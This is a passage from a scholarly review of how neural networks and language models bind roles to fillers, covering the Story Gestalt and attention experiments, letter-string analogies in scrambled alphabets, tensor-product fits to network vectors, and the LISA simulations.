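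The strongest sign of an arity effect comes from a puzzle about mutations in proteins. The model sees a measurement for every combination of the mutations and chooses the best of three or four descriptions of how they interact. With two mutations, GPT-5.2 was right 77 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the protein. With three, it was right only 16 to 35 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25. Exact-match scoring of a long list can't explain that drop, because the model picks a single option.

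Accuracy then rose to between 40 and 47 per cent with four mutations and fell below chance with five and six. The answer options also change with the number of mutations. With two, the model only has to judge whether they strengthen or weaken each other's effects, or act independently. With three, it has to choose between patterns such as a dominant pair and a three-way interaction. The correct choice depends on a numerical cut-off for which effects are large enough to count, but the example prompt does not mention it.

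## Testing whether roles are independent of the objects that fill them

Role-filler independence requires a system to treat a role the same way whichever object fills it. A system could hold six bindings at once and still fail to do this. Behavioural tests change the fillers, keep the roles the same, and check whether the answers are still correct.

### Three tests and what a conjunctive code would do

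Suppose a network reads stories about a café and answers questions such as "Who ordered?" The mildest test pairs a familiar filler with a familiar role for the first time. For example, Lois appears in the training stories, but never as a customer. A stricter test uses a filler absent from training, such as a customer called Priya. The strictest test reverses the pairings seen in training. If Anne always ordered and Bob always served in the training stories, Bob orders and Anne serves in the test story.

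In a conjunctive code, the unit for Lois as customer is never active before the first test, so its outgoing weights are untrained. If the network also gives its answers in this code, training has taught it to keep the output for Lois as customer off, and it will probably name someone else. On the second test the code fails completely, because it has no units for Priya. On the third test the network again depends on untrained units, and everything else it has learned favours Anne, so it should do worse than chance.

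A network with separate codes for roles and fillers should pass the first and third tests. The second is a less clear test of independence because, as the experiments with one-hot letters showed, even a network that separates roles from fillers cleanly can do little with an object whose code lies in directions that training never used. A network can also pass a test without separating roles from fillers. If Bob ordered from Anne in even a few training stories, a network with a conjunctive code would have trained weights for Bob as customer and might get the reversed story right.

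### Lois in the restaurant

Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019), in *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, ran versions of the first and third tests on two networks that answer questions about stories. One was the Story Gestalt model, a 1992 network that reads a story sentence by sentence and compresses it into a single vector. Its input and output layers have the same 137 units, one for every possible filler in every role, so Albert as the one who acts and Albert as the one who receives have separate units. The model therefore uses a conjunctive code for both input and output.

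The other was a sequence-to-sequence model with attention, the kind of network Google's translation system used at the time. It reads and writes one word at a time and can look back at any word of the story. Its word vectors came from word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts.

A program generated the stories from five scripts, including a visit to a restaurant and a day at the beach. Each question was a single word from one sentence, such as "tipped", and the model had to produce the whole sentence, for example "Lois tipped waiter big". An answer counted as correct only if every filler was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Puebla and colleagues reported.

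| Test stories | Story Gestalt | Sequence-to-sequence with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 87.2 | 95.4 |
| Lois or Albert visits the restaurant, which neither did in training | 7.9 | 99.6 |
| A cheap restaurant is far away or an expensive one is near, the reverse of every training story | 21.6 | 15.5 |
| The usual sentences in random order | 65.4 | 52.3 |

When Lois appeared in a restaurant story, the Story Gestalt model almost always replaced her with someone who had often appeared in restaurant stories during training, such as Barbara. The untrained-unit argument doesn't fully explain this failure. Lois had been the agent in stories from other scripts, so her unit for that role did have trained weights, but the network had still not learned to keep her name in a restaurant story.

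The attention model passed easily. Puebla and colleagues credit attention, which lets the model copy a word from the story, but the word2vec vectors may also have helped, since the vector for Lois was similar to those for the restaurant's usual visitors. When the researchers removed attention, the model got only about half of the ordinary questions right, so they could not separate the two explanations.

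Both models scored well below chance on the reversed correlation. Chance was about 50%, because the answer in each script had two possible values, such as near and far. Given a script in which the restaurant was near, for example, the models answered that it was far.

Puebla and colleagues conclude that neither network can bind independent roles and fillers dynamically. Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2021) repeated this conclusion in a journal article with the same title, based on two simulations in which each model again fell below chance at least once. But the training stories fit two rules equally well, "report the distance in the story" and "work out the distance from the price". A network that was able to bind could still have learned the second rule, much as Marcus's network learned to write 0 as the last digit. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the networks relied on the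 correlation, but weaker evidence that they could not have learned to do otherwise.

### Networks that bind fillers they have never seen

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge*, changed the training so that such shortcuts stopped working. Their stories described an evening of poetry in a café, with six roles: subject, friend, emcee, poet, drink and dessert. After each story, the network received a query such as "qpoet" and had to produce the vector of the word that filled that role. Its answer was taken to be the word whose vector was nearest to the output. All word vectors were random, so no name resembled another.

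Chen and colleagues compared four recurrent networks: a plain one, an LSTM, one with fast weights, and a Differentiable Neural Computer. The LSTM has learned gates that control what it remembers, and the Differentiable Neural Computer can read from and write to an external memory table.

In the first experiments, each role had only six possible fillers. All four networks did much better than chance on new stories about these familiar fillers. On stories with new fillers, all four scored zero, because they always answered with a filler from training.

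The researchers then gave every filler a fresh random vector in every training story, so that memorising fillers would not help. The fast-weight network and the Differentiable Neural Computer now learned to answer all six queries about fillers that had not appeared in training. The LSTM learned to answer only queries about the subject, and the plain network did not reliably learn to answer any. The subject is the easiest role to track because its filler always comes at the same point in the story, while the positions of the other fillers vary because the plot branches. An LSTM with 2,500 hidden units instead of 50, or with three layers, still reached only 25 to 30 per cent accuracy, although Chen and colleagues don't rule out success with even larger ones.

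To find out why, they tried to recover each filler from the networks' activity with a simple linear map. In the ordinary hidden state, most fillers were easy to recover just after they appeared but became harder to recover as more words arrived. In the fast weights and the external memory, fillers remained recoverable until the query. The Differentiable Neural Computer tended to write the fillers of each role to particular locations in its external memory and to read from the same locations when queried about that role. Because the location represents the role, the filler's vector need not change with its role.

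Success therefore required both a separate memory and varied fillers. The networks with external memory failed as badly as the others when they were trained on only six fillers per role. This account fits the Story Gestalt model, which had neither. It doesn't explain the attention model's failure, because that model handled Lois without difficulty and failed only on the reversed correlation.

Chen and colleagues also report that networks can handle reversed correlations, but their main test of this was easier than the restaurant test. They used 1,000 fillers, barred each one from one of four roles during training, and then tested it only in that role. The fast-weight network and the Differentiable Neural Computer were always right. By the classification above, this is a test of new pairings, because seeing a filler in three of the four roles gives the network only a weak expectation about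 the fourth. In the restaurant test, by contrast, a restaurant's price completely determined its distance.

None of the four networks consistently handled stories whose parts were reordered. They had learned to recognise a role partly by its place in the sequence, so when the order changed they could not match fillers to roles. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on shuffled stories would fix this.

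### Analogies in altered alphabets

Large language models train on so much text that researchers can rarely be sure a pairing of filler and role was absent from it. But they can write a prompt that puts familiar objects into unfamiliar roles, for example with letter-string analogies. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", most people think that "i j k l" should become "i j k m". The rule replaces the last letter with its successor, and "m" fills the role of successor to "l", a pairing a model might have learned by reading the alphabet many times. If the prompt supplies a scrambled alphabet, the old pairing gives the wrong answer, so the task is a version of the reversal test.

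The dispute began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy, including this one. That August, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put the sentence "Use this fictional alphabet" and a scrambled alphabet before the puzzles, and GPT-3 did worse. An earlier paper, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), used the same design to test GPT-4 and three other models on altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9. The models did better than chance on most of them, but relied partly on procedures that worked only for the usual version.

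*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) makes the most thorough case against the models. Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and gave the puzzles to 263 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On simple puzzles, people did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On complex puzzles, the difference was smaller because both people and models did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet.

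A second kind of puzzle, in which the solver fills a blank in a grid of digits, separates fillers from roles more clearly. Lewis and Mitchell found that neither people nor models did much worse when symbols replaced the digits. Moving the blank from its usual corner sharply reduced only the models' accuracy. The models could therefore handle new fillers in these grids, but not a blank in a new position.

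Lewis and Mitchell had circulated an earlier study in February 2024 that compared the same three models with 136 people and, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), reached the same conclusion. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to that study and to Hodel and West in April 2024 with *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code to look up those positions, and significantly worse when it could not.

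GPT-4 with code did about as well as people on the harder puzzles, but neither did very well. In these puzzles, the last letter moved two places instead of one. GPT-4 with code solved half of them, and people solved 51.5 per cent. GPT-4 with code solved two thirds of the easier puzzles.

The experiment supports the counting explanation less firmly than it appears to, because the version of GPT-4 without code had instructions to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning might have helped even if the model had never run a program. Lewis and Mitchell also asked their models for the letter before or after a given letter in each altered alphabet. The models were generally right, but they often failed when finding that letter was one step in an analogy.

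One detail does favour Webb and colleagues. Of ten puzzles that extended a sequence by skipping a letter, GPT-4 solved only the one for which it used code to measure the gap.

By November 2026 the best models could answer the original question easily. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, used the test that Webb and colleagues developed to give five models 1,200 puzzles each in a scrambled alphabet. The percentages below are for puzzles with a gap of one letter and puzzles with a gap of two.

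| Model | Gap of one | Gap of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

Four of the five beat the 51.5 per cent that people had scored on the harder puzzles. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 still got 89.3 per cent of the easier ones right. Its success is hard to square with the idea that language models can only recite the alphabet they know. However, Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, and Webb and colleagues had put their puzzles online, so the newer models may have seen some of them. (Webb and colleagues had checked for this with GPT-4, whose score hardly changed with a fresh alphabet.)

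The lower scores may also understate what the weaker models can do. The models had the most trouble repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. With a gap of two, Qwen solved 3 per cent of these puzzles, GLM 7 per cent and Kimi 48 per cent. These puzzles often have a second solution. In sorting, a similar kind of puzzle, the example might turn "x k l y w" into "x y l k w". The intended rule is to put the letters in order, but "swap the second and fourth letters" also fits the example and gives a different answer for the next string. Webb and colleagues found that all ten of GPT-4's errors on the harder repair puzzles followed a valid alternative rule, as did 46 per cent of its errors overall and 39 per cent of people's errors. Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as correct.

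### When content changes a logical judgement

Logical arguments can also keep the roles and change the fillers. Consider the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which becomes obvious if we replace roses with cats. A reasoner who grasped the form independently of the fillers would reject both versions equally often.

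Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models judged such arguments more accurately when logic and common knowledge agreed than when they conflicted. The effect is a matter of degree. One possible cause is the traces of particular words that Yang and colleagues found in Llama's codes for variables. Behaviour alone can't show whether the content affects the code for a role or enters later, when the model chooses its answer, so evidence from inside the network is needed.

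### A phone in a basket

People separate relations from objects even in quick visual judgements. Hafri, Bonner and colleagues (2024), in *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, photographed eleven pairs of household objects, once with one object inside the other and once with it resting on top. Two hundred participants each memorised a target photograph, such as a phone in a basket. They then watched a stream of photographs, each shown for just over a second, and pressed one key for the target and another for everything else. The instructions did not mention "in" or "on".

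Participants answered in about half a second and were right 96 per cent of the time. They mistook another photograph for the target more often when it showed the same relation. When the target was a phone in a basket, for example, they mistakenly responded to a knife in a cup more often than to a marker on a garbage can.

In the first experiment, one of the other photographs showed the target's own objects in the other arrangement, so participants might have attended to the relation deliberately. Hafri and colleagues left that photograph out of a second experiment, so that recognising the objects was enough to identify the target, and the effect remained. When they asked participants afterwards what categories the photographs fell into, no more than a fifth mentioned anything like "in" or "on", and the effect remained when those people were excluded. It disappeared when the researchers warped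 the objects or scrambled patches of each photograph, which preserved many visual details but removed the impression that one object was in or on another.

The effect is small. Participants wrongly responded to only about 2 per cent of the non-target photographs, and the two conditions differed by 0.27 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second.

People's confusion of a phone in a basket with a knife in a cup suggests that the visual system represents containment in the same way whatever the objects are, which is one half of role-filler independence. The other half is that an object keeps its representation when it changes roles. The photographs could not show whether this is true, because the smaller object was always in or on the larger one, and no basket was ever the thing contained.

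Hafri and colleagues found some evidence that participants also represented the objects. Participants mistook a photograph of the same objects in the other relation for the target 42 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for photographs that shared neither objects nor relation. But these errors were more common with the distorted photographs, in which the objects were hard to recognise, so they probably came mostly from colours and textures. Hafri and colleagues also leave open whether the results would hold for completely unfamiliar objects, and whether the confusion arises in perception or in visual memory.

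### Should roles be fully independent?

The people who confuse the phone with the knife also tend to accept the argument about roses. Accepting that argument is an example of what psychologists call belief bias, which is among the best-known findings about human reasoning. Webb and colleagues add that people's skill at analogy varies greatly with their expertise in the subject. If human reasoning is the standard, some dependence on content does not disqualify a network.

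Complete independence would also throw away useful knowledge about which objects usually fill which roles. Someone who hears only part of "Alice ordered a tea from Bob" can often guess the missing person from who usually orders and who usually serves. The Story Gestalt model was good at this. If a story left out how far away an expensive restaurant was, the model filled in that it was far.

Language models sometimes fail to distinguish objects that can fill a role from objects that can't. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo could all do worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. The models gave a higher probability to a sentence in which a brake hands out a parking ticket than to sentences about merely unlikely events. A brake is closely associated with cars, but it can't fill the role of ticket issuer.

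The objection applies only to a very strong form of independence. Puebla and colleagues require only that some aspect of a role stay the same whatever fills it. Hafri and colleagues point out that independence doesn't mean any object can fill any role; for example, a container needs an inside. A system can store information about which objects usually fill a role separately from its record of the present case, and use that information when the record is incomplete.

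In one of Chen's experiments, the fillers for three of the roles usually had high values in the even-numbered places of their vectors, and the fillers for the other three usually had low ones. The fast-weight network still answered accurately when the test stories broke this pattern. When the researchers blanked out the filler it was asked for, its guess was biased towards the kind that usually filled the role. Its correct answers were slightly biased in the same way, but not enough to make another word the nearest match. The Differentiable Neural Computer answered as accurately but showed no such bias, so it had no learned bias to guide its guess when the filler was missing.

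In the restaurant experiment, learning that cheap restaurants are near was useful to the networks, but they wrongly answered "near" after reading that a restaurant was far away.

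## Role and filler structure inside trained networks

A network that gets the restaurant's distance wrong may still have separate codes for roles and fillers but fail to use them, so researchers have also examined the vectors themselves. The binding ID experiments isolate one part of a vector, while McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, try to account for the whole vector. They test whether networks not designed to use tensor products still learn vectors of that form.

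### Fitting a formula to a network's vectors

Their method, DISCOVER, starts from a trained network and a guess about which fillers and roles its vectors contain. For each input, it computes

E = W( Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i ) + b.

The sum in brackets is the grid from the example of Ann and Bob, built from filler vectors f_i and role vectors r_i. The matrix W turns this sum into a vector of the same length as the network's own, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts f, r, W and b to bring E as close as possible to the network's real vectors. The researchers then replace the real vector with E and count how often the network's output is still entirely correct.

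Their first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. The vector must therefore contain both the letters and their places, but the formula fits only if it combines them in a very regular way. If the roles are "first", "second" and so on, then

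E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z),

because V replaces Q in first place and the two copies of S cancel. Nothing in the network's design forces its vectors to obey such equations.

McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the network and tried several kinds of role. The best roles give each letter's position from both ends, so M in Q M Z C is second from the left and third from the right. With these roles, the decoder gave the right output at least 99.98 per cent of the time in every copy. Positions counted only from the right worked nearly as well, and positions counted only from the left worked poorly, as one would expect when the output begins with the last letter. Giving every letter the same role, which records the letters but not their order, failed on this task but worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

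Schemes with more roles did not always fit better. One scheme defines a letter's role by its two neighbours, which gives 729 possible roles, but it fit worse than counting from both ends, which needs only 21.

The result also held for other small networks. McCoy and colleagues trained fully connected networks, recurrent networks and two versions of the transformer to copy, reverse or interleave letters (interleaving turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z). With the formula, average accuracy stayed above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and was 97.3 per cent in the other.

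### From small networks to language models

In a transformer, no single vector obviously represents a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, which can draw on all the earlier words, and trained a separate decoder to rebuild the sentence from it. They tested seven language models, the largest being Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with either the real vectors or those computed from the formula. For longer sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar. Because the decoder was a new network, these results show what information the vectors contain but not whether the language model uses it.

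In the next experiment, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, six kinds of problem: arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs whose output it had to predict, and sentences to turn into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the model's vectors for each problem with the formula's in all 25 layers, and the model answered from the replacements without an extra decoder.

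The formula treated each token's vector as containing that token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" therefore holds five fillers, and the role of "spy" combines the word's own position (subject noun) with the vector's position (object noun). When vectors built with these roles replaced the model's own, accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points (in arithmetic). Accuracy was lower on every task with a formula that included only each vector's own token.

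A good fit leaves several questions open. A rich set of roles can fit a simpler code. For example, roles that number positions from both ends also fit a network that numbers them only from the left. W can also turn a tensor product into a circular convolution, so the fit can't distinguish between the two. The formula doesn't describe how the network produces its vectors. The researchers chose the roles by hand and picked tasks that a short program could solve perfectly, which is not true of most uses of language.

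### Moving an adjective

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, replacing one pair with another should have the same effect on the rest of the network as changing the input. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-OSS to put the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. They subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as the adjective of the object and added its vector for "polite" as the adjective of the subject. The model should then answer as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

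Across 31 kinds of edit, each attempted 100 times, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. Moving an adjective from object to subject worked 98.0 per cent of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase, which involves many more pairs, worked 89.2 per cent of the time. Other edits swapped two numbers in a sum or moved a letter from one Python list to another.

Each of these edits changed every vector that should contain a trace of the word. When the researchers changed only the vectors at the word itself, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but moving it to a new role worked much less often. So a word's identity is encoded mostly at its own token, while its role is spread over several tokens.

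Moving a word might only change its place in the order of words. To check, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of edits that move a word by the same distance but between different grammatical roles. For example, "popular" goes from fifth to eighth place in both of these changes:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
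- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Edits applied to the right sentence succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time. Edits applied to the wrong sentence succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time in twelve of sixteen comparisons, and 38 to 61 per cent of the time in the other four, all involving relative clauses. Word order therefore has some influence, but if it were all that mattered, the vector for one edit would work equally well on the other sentence.

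### Withholding pairs from the formula

None of this rules out a conjunctive code. If the filler and role vectors are both one-hot, each pair has its own column in W, and the formula becomes a lookup table with an unrelated vector for every pair. The formula could then fit a network that stores "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated units. The edits would also work, because the table contains the vectors to add and subtract.

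McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. The fitting examples might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject. If the network builds its vector for "scientist as subject" from a code for the word and a code for the role, the formula can learn each code from other examples and combine them to predict the vector. If the network stores the pair as a separate unit, the other examples provide no basis for predicting its vector.

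They compared the results with a generous estimate of what a conjunctive code would allow. Suppose a network copies the list A M C D Q W, and the formula has never met A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. The estimate assumes that M, Q and W end up in the right places and that A, C and D are known to be somewhere in the list. Three letters can go into three empty places in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a guess is right one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the chance is

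1/n!,

which is 50 per cent for two pairs, about 4 per cent for four and under 1 per cent for five. With one withheld pair it is 100 per cent, because only one letter and one place are left, so only examples with two or more withheld pairs can count as evidence.

To validate the test, the researchers built two networks whose encodings they knew. One encoder computed a tensor product, and the other assigned each letter-place pair its own random vector. The formula fitted both networks well on the pairs used to fit it. On withheld pairs, it still worked for the tensor-product network but failed completely for the other.

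The formula usually did far better than 1/n! on trained networks. Among the small networks, the only exception was the standard transformer trained to interleave letters, though results for some of the others varied a lot between runs. The formula also did far better than 1/n! in the middle layers of all seven language models, but in some of them it did no better than 1/n! in the first layer. For GPT-OSS, the exception was arithmetic. The runs McCoy and colleagues used for tuning withheld two pairs, so 1/n! was 50 per cent. Accuracy in those runs was 43 per cent for arithmetic, 94 for syllogisms and 100 for the other four tasks. GPT-OSS may therefore store numbers in sums more like a conjunctive code, even though edits that swapped two numbers succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time.

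The result depends on a penalty that pushes the filler and role vectors to use few dimensions. In tuning runs on three language models with five withheld pairs, accuracy was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. The penalty steers the fit away from the lookup table, which would match the fitting examples just as well. It can't create regularity that the network lacks, as the failure on the random-vector network confirms. McCoy and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using withheld pairs that were not in the final test.

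Sentences in this test followed fixed templates, such as "the NOUN VERBED the NOUN, and the NOUN VERBED the NOUN", so withholding a noun as subject also withheld it from that position in the sentence. The test therefore can't distinguish grammatical roles from word positions.

The withheld pairs were new only to the formula, because the network had trained on all kinds of text or on lists with every letter in every place. The test therefore concerns how the network represents combinations it has already seen. It provides no evidence about how the network would behave on a combination missing from its training, which the Lois test measured.

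### Evidence from related methods

Researchers study vectors with several tools that developed separately. Zhang and McCoy (2026) show in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a single fitted formula can reproduce four of them.

One tool is the vector analogy. For networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers, adding and subtracting the vectors for whole lists gives

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩.

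According to the formula, this works because the last two terms on the left differ only in having 5 instead of 1 in second place, and that difference is W applied to (f_5 − f_1) ⊗ r_2nd, whatever the rest of the list contains. In analogies, the predicted differences worked at least as well as the differences between real vectors.

Zhang and McCoy built probes without further training by approximately reversing W. These probes read a role with its dual vector and compare the result with the known fillers. For EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the built probe identified the subject every time, and an ordinary trained probe did so 99.8 per cent of the time. For ModernBERT, the built probe was right 89.6 per cent of the time and the trained probe 99.3 per cent. The built probes use the same filler vectors for subjects and objects, so their success is evidence that these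 models represent a noun in much the same way in both roles.

The formula also reproduced sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a few learned directions, and activation patching, a causal intervention that copies vectors between runs. In the patching experiment, Zhang and McCoy changed the subject from "actor" to "linguist" and measured how much the model's answer changed to match. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the formula's edits correlated above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching in three language models.

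The formula explained 64 to 74 per cent of the variation in the full-stop vectors of those models, compared with at least 90 per cent for models designed to represent sentences. Language models therefore store much other information at a full stop besides these pairs of nouns or verbs with roles.

Zhang and McCoy withheld pairs too, but their list test is less demanding. Each test list contained at least one withheld pair, and average accuracy was 94.0 per cent. By the 1/n! standard, success on a list with only one such pair is no evidence against a conjunctive code. Their sentence test is more informative. The formula explained 95.1 per cent of the variation in sentences with withheld nouns, compared with 97.3 per cent in ordinary test sentences. Only three words vary in these sentences, so the figure should have dropped much further if the formula had failed to predict one of them.

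A separate group found similar structure in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello to predict legal moves. Earlier work had shown that its vectors record the state of the board, with a separate direction for each of the three possible states of the 64 squares, or 192 in all. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these directions with a probe made of one vector per square, one per state and a matrix that binds them. This probe matched the 99 per cent accuracy of the 192 separate directions with 57.5 per cent as many parameters. When the researchers used it to alter a square in the network's record of the board, the predicted moves matched the altered board almost perfectly.

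With 64 numbers per square vector, such a probe could reproduce any set of directions, even unrelated ones. The evidence of shared structure is that it also succeeds with 52 numbers per vector, a modest compression.

### Three readings of the results

McCoy and colleagues connect their findings to a long dispute about symbols, the discrete units that programs and grammars combine by rules. Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks means theories of thought can do without symbols, which are at best a rough description. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. In 1988 Smolensky proposed an intermediate position, limitivism, which holds that networks approximate symbol systems closely but not exactly.

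McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, favour limitivism. They reject eliminativism, arguing that the networks contain symbolic structure and that editing it changes the networks' answers in the expected way. Their first argument against implementationalism is that the edits succeed only 90.3 per cent of the time, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly to all of them. Their second comes from the full stops in complex sentences. The decoder rebuilt 71 per cent of the sentences from the real vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96 per cent from the formula's vectors, although it had trained only on the real ones. They conclude that the decoder relies on a role-filler structure that is present but noisy in the real vectors and exact in the formula's.

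These arguments against implementationalism are weaker than they look. An edit can fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or because the formula fitted badly, rather than because of anything in the network. For the full stops, the formula computes its vectors from the words of the sentence, but the model's own vector may have lost some of those words. Part of the difference between 71 and 96 per cent may therefore be due to forgetting, which would also happen in a symbol system with limited memory.

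Eliminativists can also reply that they never denied that symbolic descriptions can be useful, and that the descriptions here fit tasks chosen for being fully systematic. The disagreement is then about whether a network's departures from the formula are noise or useful. McCoy and colleagues suspect they are useful, perhaps because they help networks with the parts of language that don't follow strict rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which McCoy co-wrote, similarly argues that because people also follow rules imperfectly, networks trained on symbolic behaviour may describe human thinking more precisely than purely symbolic models do.

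### Why networks still fail on new combinations

Networks often handle new pairings of roles and fillers poorly, which is surprising if they build their vectors out of roles and fillers. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks had to convert sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

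They suggest this is because a network may develop the structure only for combinations that occurred in its training. They illustrate this with word2vec, which stores an independent vector for every word. In a well-known result, which later researchers have disputed, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But if the training text had never included "queen", training would not have shaped that word's vector, and the sum would not have matched it. A network could therefore have perfectly regular vectors for everything it has met and still fail on anything new.

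This is consistent with the success on withheld pairs, since those pairs had appeared in training. But the word2vec example doesn't fit the hedgehog case well. In that example the word itself is missing from training, whereas "hedgehog" appears in training and only its pairing with the object role is missing. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position, so training on the word as a subject changes the vector it starts from when the word is an object. The explanation is incomplete without a reason why a network that can bind other words from training to the object role would not bind this one.

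One possible reason is a lack of variety in training. In the café experiments, even networks with a separate memory could bind unfamiliar fillers only after training on varied fillers. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in vision, where a regular linear structure emerges in three phases as the training data become more diverse. It also warns that learning structured representations does not guarantee generalisation.

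Other failures are harder to explain by missing combinations. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) examines networks trained on many small tasks, each with its own rules to work out from examples. The networks failed to apply rules of a kind absent from their training, as McCoy and colleagues would expect. But they also failed to chain rules together even when they could answer each part correctly on its own. Missing combinations could explain this second failure only if using one rule's output as another's input counted as a new combination, and an explanation that broad would fit almost any failure.

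DISCOVER could test the explanation. Researchers would train a network without "hedgehog" as an object, fit the formula to the vectors for other sentences, compute the vector the missing combination should have, and put it into the network. If the network then answered correctly, its original mistake would lie in producing the vector, as McCoy and colleagues suggest. If it still answered wrongly, the later layers would be at fault, because they could not use the right vector. McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only when fitting the formula, so their experiments do not distinguish these possibilities.

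## Whether the three properties must be built in

None of the networks that McCoy and colleagues examined with DISCOVER had parts designed for binding, yet most of their vectors fitted a formula with separate codes for roles and fillers. Many researchers still think a system needs parts designed for binding. Some doubt that ordinary training can ever produce the ability to bind. Others think it can but needs far too many examples, a view with much better support.

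### Binding as a dedicated mechanism

Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, hold that symbolic thought requires both dynamic binding and role-filler independence. They think dynamic binding alone is not enough, because cats, monkeys and even fruit flies seem to have it. A cat in a strange room knows at once which surfaces it can walk on, which only requires binding one role, "can walk on", to the surface in front of it. Reaching for a glass also requires only one role, "distance from my hand", because one of the two things involved is always the animal's own hand. "Fits inside" needs two roles, since anything can fill either one. To reason about relations like this, a system has to join two role-filler pairs into one fact. It also needs mapping, the step that matched Mary with Tom in the story of the jealous lover.

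They tested this in 17 simulations with four versions of LISA, the model that binds by synchrony. All four could bind. One could also join pairs, one could also map, one could do both and one could do neither. In one task, the model saw a small toy and a large box and had to infer that the toy could go on top. Its memory held one useful example, a mouse that was smaller than a breadbox and could go on top of it. But the modellers had chosen features that made the toy more similar to a fork than to the mouse, and the memory listed the fork as something that could not go on top. The two versions that could join pairs inferred the right answer. The other two failed, including the one that could map. Every version that could not map failed another task, which was about using a stick to get termites out of a mound. Only the version that could both join pairs and map worked out where to pour the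 water in an unfamiliar coffee maker.

Within LISA, neither ability makes up for the lack of the other. The simulations provide little evidence about other designs, because every version was LISA, either complete or with parts removed, and the modellers wrote the features of each object and role by hand.

Hummel and Heaton acknowledge that transformers are the hard case for this view. They allow that attention may resemble dynamic binding or replace it, but doubt that it is as flexible, because how a transformer changes its connections depends on its training. As evidence, they report asking three systems from 2025 (o4-mini-high, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) for a photorealistic picture of a tent on the wing of a plane, with the plane parked on the wing of a seagull. The pictures often fused the plane with the bird or put things in the wrong places. Hummel and Heaton expect training to fix any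 particular example, but expect errors of the same type to persist.

The argument about training is weak. Training fixes the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, just as it fixes the parameters of any learned mechanism. But the attention weights, which do the binding, also depend on the prompt. The binding IDs in language models likewise link an item to whatever the prompt pairs it with. The pictures are better evidence, although they can't show whether a system misunderstood the request or understood it and drew it badly.

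### Letting only relations through

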